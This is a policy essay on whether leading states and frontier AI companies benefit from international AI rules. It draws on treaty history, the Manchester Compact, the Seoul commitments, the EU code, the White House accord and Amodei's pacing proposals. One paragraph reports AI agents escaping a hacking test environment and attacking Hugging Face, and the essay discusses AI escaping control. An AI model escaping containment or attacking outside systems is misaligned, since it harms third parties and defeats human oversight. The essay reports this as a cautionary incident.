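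Hiebert argues in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that middle powers (countries with some influence but no claim to lead) should write a code of conduct now and preserve it until the military powers see its value. But the military powers may never see it. Several European countries have just left the mine ban because they feared Russia, so they are unlikely to give up autonomous drones.

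That is also a reason to question how many of the 163 states that voted for negotiations in October would sign a treaty. Voting for a UN resolution is much easier than giving up a weapon. Anews reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, insists a binding text is still possible within the CCW because the experts may recommend one. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule but still called for negotiations within the CCW.

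Bergstrom prefers a modest treaty that the military powers accept, and cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. The United States had resisted any rule because it feared losing other military lasers. Then the Pentagon adopted a limited ban of its own, and American negotiators used it to broker a compromise that still allowed those other lasers. The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so the United States could try the same approach. It would be harder with autonomous weapons, because armies want them much more than they wanted blinding lasers.

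A treaty outside the CCW would probably be worse for the United States than a modest one inside it. The United States would lose its power to soften the text, its allies might take on duties that complicate joint operations, and the treaty would not affect Russian weapons. The possibility that other states will take negotiations outside the CCW therefore gives the United States some reason to concede more before 2028. Supporters of a treaty could make their threat to leave more believable by drafting their own text now.

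### Whether the leader is exposed to the harm

Of the past cases, the ozone treaty is the best match for frontier AI. Americans were exposed to the harm from ozone loss no matter who caused it, and they would likewise be exposed if an AI system escaped control, no matter who built it.

The evidence of danger is much less certain for AI than it was for ozone depletion, because scientists had measured a hole in the ozone layer by 1987, while nobody can measure the chance of losing control of AI. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in November 2026 that AI could outpace people's ability to control it, but said it was "highly uncertain" about this, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports that Trump has called warnings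 of an existential danger a hoax.

A disaster might change the current president's mind or a later president's. Chatham House (2026) argues that lasting international rules more often follow disasters than foresight. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the 2007–08 financial crisis led to new global rules for banks.

But disasters do not always lead to stronger agreements. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, for example, did not lead to inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments must also still be able to negotiate after a disaster, and people who fear superintelligence doubt that they would be.

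### How long the lead lasts

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted four years, so the United States could debate the Baruch Plan for two years and still be the only country with a bomb. With a lead of six to eight months in AI, it would lose its monopoly on any new capability long before talks of that length ended.

Rivals can also catch up more easily in AI than they could in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union stole American bomb designs but still had to build reactors and factories before it could use them. A company that steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model, and distillation doesn't require theft.

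A short lead weakens the argument that the United States should stay out of agreements to keep its technology to itself, but it also leaves less time to correct a bad agreement. The naval powers could set limits for a decade or more because a battleship lasted for 20 years. Negotiators would have to revisit a limit on AI at least every year or two, and each time the leader would bargain from a position it could not have predicted when it joined.

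### Whether the technology is a weapon or a general tool

Most arms treaties ban something that only armies want. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that frontier AI, unlike conventional tools, can serve many purposes. Fossil fuels also have many uses, so the Kyoto Protocol is the closest past case to a general ceiling on AI training. A ceiling would hold back medical research along with cyberweapons, and the country with the largest AI industry would probably give up the most.

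The comparison with Kyoto makes a ceiling look worse than it is, though. Kyoto would have forced Americans to cut back on things they already did, while companies under a ceiling could keep using and selling all their existing models. But economists could at least estimate what Kyoto would cost. Nobody knows what the next generation of models will be able to do, so any estimate of what the leader would lose is largely a guess.

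The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how to regulate something with good and bad uses. It bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so a factory may make chlorine for drinking water but not for shells. Governments could similarly ban companies from releasing models that help people design viruses. But unlike a chemist, who knows in advance what a factory will make, developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

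### Whether companies own it

Governments owned the battleships, bombs and mines that earlier treaties limited, but companies own frontier AI, as they owned the CFC business. The Montreal Protocol is therefore again the closest case. However, DuPont had substitutes for CFCs and many other products to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no substitute for frontier models and not much else to sell.

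Private ownership also means that a government may not know whether its own country is complying. AISI can't compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The American government knew how many battleships it had in 1922, but it would need new laws and many more inspectors at home before it could make a reliable promise about AI.

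### Whether breaches show

A ceiling on computing power is most like the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons. Instruments could detect a large explosion from another continent but could only estimate its size.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists disagreed, because shock waves travelled more easily through the rock at the main Soviet test site than in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size looked bigger there. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site, and the treaty took effect in 1990 with new inspection rules.

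Large data centres, like nuclear tests, are easier to detect than to check for compliance with a limit. But a secret AI project becomes easier to hide every year, as better training methods reduce the computing power it needs. An explosion at the 150-kiloton limit set by the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty is no harder to detect now than it was then.

Chatham House thinks that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to a model's weights or training. If so, any limit would have to be crude enough to enforce by counting chips and measuring electricity use.

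### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact will show how far other countries can get before the United States and China agree. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker", citing its ties with the EU, the United States and China. He wants G20 leaders to agree on the Compact when they meet in Manchester on November 27–28, 2027.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four safeguards. They depend on the United States and China to different degrees:

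| Safeguard | What other countries could do alone |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Require this of systems used on their territory, but not of models in American or Chinese laboratories |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Share reports about products sold in their markets |
| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Test released models, and unreleased ones if companies agree |
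| AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Fund useful research, but not stop the spread of models published elsewhere |

None of the four safeguards limits how capable a model may be, so American companies could accept them all and keep their lead. The Compact is therefore a better test of whether the Trump administration will accept an AI safety agreement it didn't write than of whether the United States would accept a limit on capability.

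The early signs are poor. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that his officials planned to press other G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. They got what they wanted in the Carolina Principles. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* suggests that China signed because weak outside rules help both it and the US keep their dominance. If that is right, the two countries Britain most needs both want a weak text.

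British officials hope to start with something like the "coalition of the willing", the countries that promised to help secure Ukraine after the war. According to enikos.gr, a Greek news site relaying a Politico report, their plan is for countries to agree first on technical standards that AI companies could largely enforce themselves. A formal agreement would come later and would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026.

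Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs both the United States and China to join. The Compact's main purpose does require both countries, because the systems most likely to escape control will probably be American or Chinese. The first stage depends on them less, since a coalition could agree on how to test models or report accidents and leave room for them to join later.

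Burnham has said that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but detailed talks will hardly begin before next year. He hopes to follow Gordon Brown, who used the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks, because the crisis had begun in the United States and had already hurt it badly.

The G20 has acted without its most powerful member before. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and most of the other members still adopted a declaration, though it did not commit the United States to anything.

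### What smaller powers can withhold

Smaller powers can try to influence the leaders through access to their own markets. In autumn 2026, 20 countries and the EU called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Norway and Finland led the group, which included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. American companies would not want to lose all those customers at once.

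But these countries also need the models. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reported a warning from Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it forced companies to accept independent testing. A large group of countries could require testing at less risk, since companies would lose more by leaving. Trade penalties helped the ozone treaty in the same way, but countries could do without imported CFCs fairly easily. Market rules also apply mainly to what companies sell, so a developer could keep a dangerous model for its own use.

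Chip supply seems to offer more leverage, because so much of it depends on the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. If those countries refused to supply anyone who broke a training limit, both leading powers would have to take the limit seriously.

They are very unlikely to do this to the United States, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on it for protection and the Dutch machines contain American parts. They could more safely decline to help it. The United States needs their cooperation to keep advanced chips and equipment from China. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that a new measure of this kind is already meeting opposition in the Netherlands. Suppliers could support American export controls on the condition that the United States joins an AI agreement. This would work only if the suppliers acted together, and each would be tempted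 to make its own deal with Washington.

**Shared standards** are probably the easiest of the three to use. Ten other countries have set up institutes like AISI, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. If they all accepted the same safety tests, a developer could save time by running those tests once, even if its own government had not endorsed them. American companies would then be following rules that the United States had not helped to write.

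Standards lose this appeal if they split into two competing sets. Chan and Alden warn that this could happen if the G7 group of rich democracies leads one regime and China leads another. China's new World AI Cooperation Organisation makes such a split more likely. A country that wants to influence both leading powers would then have to persuade each that the standards did not belong to the other.

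These levers can make refusal somewhat more damaging to a leading power, but they probably can't force it to accept a limit it thinks would make it lose the race.

### Which cases people study

Most of the refusals scholars discuss are American, so it is hard to separate how leading powers behave in general from how the United States behaves. Some refusals may have less to do with American power than with the Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties, which few other countries share. Historians also have much less to study from Soviet and Chinese leaders than from the United States, which publishes its debates.

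Other leading powers have sometimes behaved differently. Britain had the world's strongest navy in 1856, when it accepted the Declaration of Paris, which abolished privateering (the licensing of private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels) and protected most enemy goods on neutral ships. Privateering mattered more to weaker countries than to Britain. The United States refused to join, partly because its navy was small and it relied on privateers in wartime.

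Famous failures are also easier to remember than treaties that everyone obeys. Critics of AI treaties often cite Versailles and the Soviet biological weapons programme. A fair count of successes and failures would also include a treaty they rarely mention, the 1971 ban on placing nuclear weapons on the seabed, which both superpowers joined and apparently obeyed.

Counting every treaty that was kept without incident as a success would make treaties look too effective. Neither superpower badly wanted nuclear weapons on the seabed, so the treaty banning them there had little to prevent. Evidence from the G20 has a similar problem. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found no language of competition or rivalry about AI. The documents show that governments can discuss AI politely for years, but during the same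 period the United States began restricting chip exports to China.

The count also leaves out treaties that nobody proposed because a leading power would obviously have refused. The most useful cases for AI are those in which a leading power badly wanted what the treaty would have limited, and there are few of those. Britain wanted to be free to blockade Germany and never ratified the Declaration of London. In 1922 the United States accepted limits on battleships, the most valued weapon of the time, but Congress was already reluctant to pay for more.

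## Whether leading developers gain from common rules

The companies that build AI models and the governments that would sign a treaty limiting those models don't always want the same thing. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the council to support international safety standards, while the American government rejected global control of AI.

### How a company's choice differs from a state's

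A government can stay out of a treaty it dislikes, but a company can only lobby against it, because the company has to obey once the treaty becomes national law. The company must also follow foreign laws wherever it has customers, even if its own government objects to them.

A leading developer's closest rivals are often in the same country. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in November 2026 that American frontier companies are usually at most a few months apart and usually lead Chinese models by no more than six to 12 months. An American law could therefore bind a leading American developer's closest competitors without a treaty.

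Rival companies that agree to slow AI development might be breaking the law, even though their governments are free to make such an agreement. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a plain restriction on output, which is illegal whatever the motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers forbid competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

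Companies would face less antitrust risk if they shared safety research and each set its own timetable, but that would not slow any of them down. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competitors discuss joint limits. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations of his proposal within hours.

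### What a company gains and loses

Common rules benefit a leading developer mainly by placing the same burdens on its rivals. Anthropic's recent conduct gives a rough idea of how much this matters. The company is testing a rule that it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that its CEO, Amodei, wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic is testing alone is thus roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it says it would accept if every frontier company had to wait.

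Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). If Anthropic leads its closest American rival by three months, that delay could use up about half of its lead. Under a common rule, a developer would lose less of its lead through such delays, so managers would feel less pressure to cut safety work before a release.

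Common rules can also protect a careful company from a careless one. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere might have ended the whole industry. AI developers had a milder warning in July 2026. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped their test environment. Hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Federal Trade Commission has since investigated Anthropic and other companies as well as OpenAI, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*. Anthropic had incidents of its own, so OpenAI's mistake does not fully explain why Anthropic was investigated.

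A company that sells in dozens of countries would gain legal certainty too, since passing one set of tests is cheaper than passing several.

But a company that joins common rules may lose secrets. In September Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the access has fallen short of that promise because the companies have intellectual property to hide. A company that is nervous about American evaluators it invited in will be much more nervous about Chinese inspectors.

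A public promise can also create liability. The FTC can treat a broken promise as a deceptive business practice, and shareholders may sue if the promise misled them. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise it to promise less than it already does. And when a rule has gaps, the companies that follow it lose some business to those that don't.

### How companies kept the Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to say what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

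Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, was one of the 16 signatories, although China did not endorse the ministers' statement at the same summit. A company that wants foreign customers may have a reason to sign that its government does not have.

By late 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks. Lily Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI graded them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice of the other 11 on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the weakness had a known solution. The grades measure only what companies wrote down, and some may do more.

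Some companies missed the deadlines in the Seoul commitments. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft of its safety framework in February 2025, said it would finish within three months, and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Neither company faced a penalty, because the commitments include none.

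Companies did somewhat better on an earlier set of promises, made to the Biden White House in 2023. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) and found an average of just over 50%. OpenAI came first with 83%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, but the scores relied on public information, and a company with good security might not want to describe it.

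The Seoul commitments made it easy for a leading developer to look responsible, but they did little to restrain its competitors, since a rival could sign, publish something vague and carry on as before.

### What signing the European code has meant

The European Union's AI Act binds every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. It requires developers of the most advanced models to deal with dangers such as losing control of a model or a model helping someone develop biological weapons, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The EU's 2025 code of practice is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it has a recognised way to show that it obeys the law.

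Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral signed the whole code, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts would harm innovation. Meta did not sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

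Although Meta refused to sign the code, it still has to show in some other way that it complies with the law. The European Commission said before enforcement began that companies outside the code could expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's adherence to the code into account when it sets a fine.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion.

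The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or August 24 according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Some of the requests covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Most such companies had signed the code, so signing probably did not spare them from the requests.

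Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. So far, ignoring the regulator seems to attract more attention than declining to sign. It is too soon to tell whether signatories will get smaller fines.

Some companies may hope that the US government will protect them. When the European Commission said it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. Such help could be valuable, but it would make a company's position in Europe depend on a trade dispute.

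### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and an internal team should check that this monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and a board committee should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

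Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* notes that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Companies apparently do not have to publish the auditors' findings, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). AI Central argues that the accord required almost nothing new because every signatory already had all four layers in some form.

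The accord could still matter if regulators or courts take the promises seriously. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the companies as saying they are "committed to doing this" whether or not anyone requires it. A company that dropped its outside audits would now have to explain why.

Comparing the three texts shows which companies object to oversight and which object only to some kinds of it:

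| Company | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Refused | Signed |
| xAI | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |

Meta signed the two texts that had no regulator behind them and refused the one that did. Microsoft's and Amazon's decisions are harder to interpret. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, but nobody has explained why their companies did not sign the accord. Both companies had already signed the stricter European code, so they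 probably had no great objection to the accord's content.

### What company leaders ask of governments

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Security Council on September 23 that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He said that governments accountable to the public should shape those decisions and that this would require international cooperation (The Korea Times, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

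Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify compliance, and an international system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*. None of these would limit how capable a model may be. He also said Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe, but called the problem bigger than any one company.

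The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the same meeting that governments should not believe companies that say they are trapped in a race, because the companies chose to race. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him as saying that the race "is not a law of nature". Nobody forces a company to compete at the frontier, but if one dropped out the others would probably carry on, so a common rule could achieve more than a single company's restraint.

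Amodei had set out a broader plan eleven days earlier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
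3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this commitment lets others watch the company without slowing it down, and that in the CEO's essay any real slowdown depended on other people.

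The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of proposed agreements with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei compares to the nuclear treaties that capped missiles in the 1970s. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where AI is answering everyday questions.

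In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announces the training delay and the 14-day wait, which partly answer the complaint that Anthropic would not slow down alone. He also proposes five principles for an American law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, admit outside evaluators, and wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. An agency could also stop them from training or deploying a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

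### What they promised and lobbied for

Leading developers, much like states, attach conditions to their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protection, but promised to announce any such change. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it weakened this to a promise to delay if it believed both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

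Anthropic's condition that it will delay a dangerous model only if it is ahead makes some sense. A delay by the leading company postpones when anyone has such a model, but may protect nobody if a competitor is already ahead. However, Anthropic decides for itself whether it is ahead. Such promises would be much more useful if an outside body compared companies' unreleased models.

OpenAI's lobbying has not always matched its public support for regulation. Altman asked the US Senate in 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for models costing more than $100 million to train. In 2025 it asked the White House to shield companies from state AI laws. By September 2026, according to AI Central, it had dropped its opposition to California's safety bills. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed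 the White House accord, but he had helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that fights strict state AI laws.

Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently, though not entirely so. It asked California to weaken parts of SB 1047 before giving the bill cautious support. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, the milder law that California passed instead, and in early 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

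### Whether the leaders want to shut out smaller firms

Many critics think Anthropic wants rules because they would keep newcomers out. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a process economists call regulatory capture. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) applies the idea to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who accepts outside evaluators at his company and wants the government to require them for everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

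The White House accord gives the critics some evidence. It suggests that Congress might later turn the four layers into law, and the six signatories already have the auditors and committees that such a law would require. Europe's maximum fine could also be harder on small developers, because €15 million is more than 3% of turnover for any company with sales below €500 million, though the Commission has to keep fines proportionate.

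Il Foglio's other evidence is weaker. It notes that companies spent $5.3 billion on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025 and infers that they were not paying for fewer rules. But companies also lobby to stop rules. For example, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, even though the bill would have exempted nearly every small developer and so should have appealed to large companies that wanted to burden their rivals.

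Amodei's proposals don't look much like a plan to exclude start-ups. They apply to companies at or near the frontier, where the price of computing power keeps out small firms far more effectively than an audit would. His waiting period applies to models much more capable than earlier ones, so it would usually slow the leader first and give the next company time to catch up. He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he would not exempt a company from liability for harm just because it followed the regulations. A company seeking protection from competitors would more likely have asked for a single, weak national law.

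The critics have a better case on open-weight models. If an agency can block models that lack safeguards, a developer whose users can remove the safeguards may be unable to comply. Anthropic would then lose some of its cheapest competition. But nobody can recall a published model, so there is also a real safety argument for the rule. The economist Bruce Yandle called such coalitions "Bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, one for profit and the other on principle. A rule that prevents serious harm may be worth having even though some of its supporters will profit from it.

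Capture could also happen after a law passes. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, complained that Amodei spoke at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who would regulate it. Trump said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord. According to The American Conservative, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, and Accenture may hesitate to embarrass its client for fear of losing that income. Governments could reduce this danger by choosing the evaluators themselves and paying them from a levy on all frontier companies.

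### Whether voluntary pledges keep laws away

Companies may also make promises in the hope of avoiding regulation. The American chemical industry did this after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Companies adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care, but the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members had cut their pollution no faster than other chemical companies. The programme had no real penalties at the time, and companies with poor records could use membership to deflect scrutiny.

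The timing of the White House accord fits this suspicion. Several signatories had spent September asking for binding federal rules, then, as AI Central notes, accepted a text that required less than they had publicly demanded. Trump could point to the accord as proof that companies were policing themselves.

Signing the pledge does not prove that the companies preferred it to a law, because they could not have got a law from Trump that afternoon. At the White House, Amodei told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to the Associated Press. Two months later he published his outline of a law and wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely.

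Pledges have also helped produce laws. The frameworks that companies promised in Seoul became the model for much of the safety chapter in the European code, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish similar ones. The Seoul commitments do not appear to have prevented regulation in either place, although Congress has still not passed a comparable federal law.

The greater danger is that pledges will determine how strict later laws are, because legislators often start from what an industry already does. The companies themselves wrote the frameworks that SaferAI graded at 35% or less. We can learn more about a company's intentions from whether it supports any rule that would require it to change. By that standard, Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait is serious and the accord is not.

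### When a company needs what its government refuses

Leading developers would benefit most clearly from agreements on testing and accident reporting. These would add little burden, because the developers already test their models, and would help them in every foreign market. A company also needs to hear about a competitor's accident before its own agents cause a similar one. When the American government stays out of such agreements, it spares its developers very little and reduces their influence over standards they may have to meet anyway.

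A company's need for a treaty limiting the pace of AI progress depends on the law at home. Without a domestic limit, an American company worries mainly about other American companies. A strict domestic limit removes that worry but slows the whole country. If a 60-to-90-day wait delayed each generation of models by that long, a national lead of six to eight months would be gone after two to four generations. The real loss would probably be smaller, since companies could continue other research during the wait. Still, the stricter the American law, the more American developers would need China to accept a similar limit, which only the US government can negotiate.

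Developers might not like the concessions such a treaty would require. Amodei wants stronger controls on chip exports as well as talks, and China's Global Times called his plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. If China demanded chips in return for agreeing to a limit, Nvidia would gain customers, while Anthropic and OpenAI would face better-equipped competitors. But a ceiling on computing power would hurt Nvidia more than Anthropic or OpenAI, because Nvidia's business is selling chips.

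Companies that trail the leaders have less reason to want such a treaty. Musk replied to Amodei's first essay with "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, but he did not say which limits he would accept. A waiting period for only the most advanced models would help his company catch up, and a ceiling it had not yet reached would help it even more. A freeze on new training would keep it behind for as long as the freeze lasted.

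Developers can adopt some common rules without their government by letting foreign institutes test their models, signing other countries' codes and sharing accident reports. These steps would not slow a Chinese competitor, and developers have so far not persuaded the US government to try to slow one. The heads of four leading American developers endorsed some form of pacing in September, but Trump rejected a slowdown within days.
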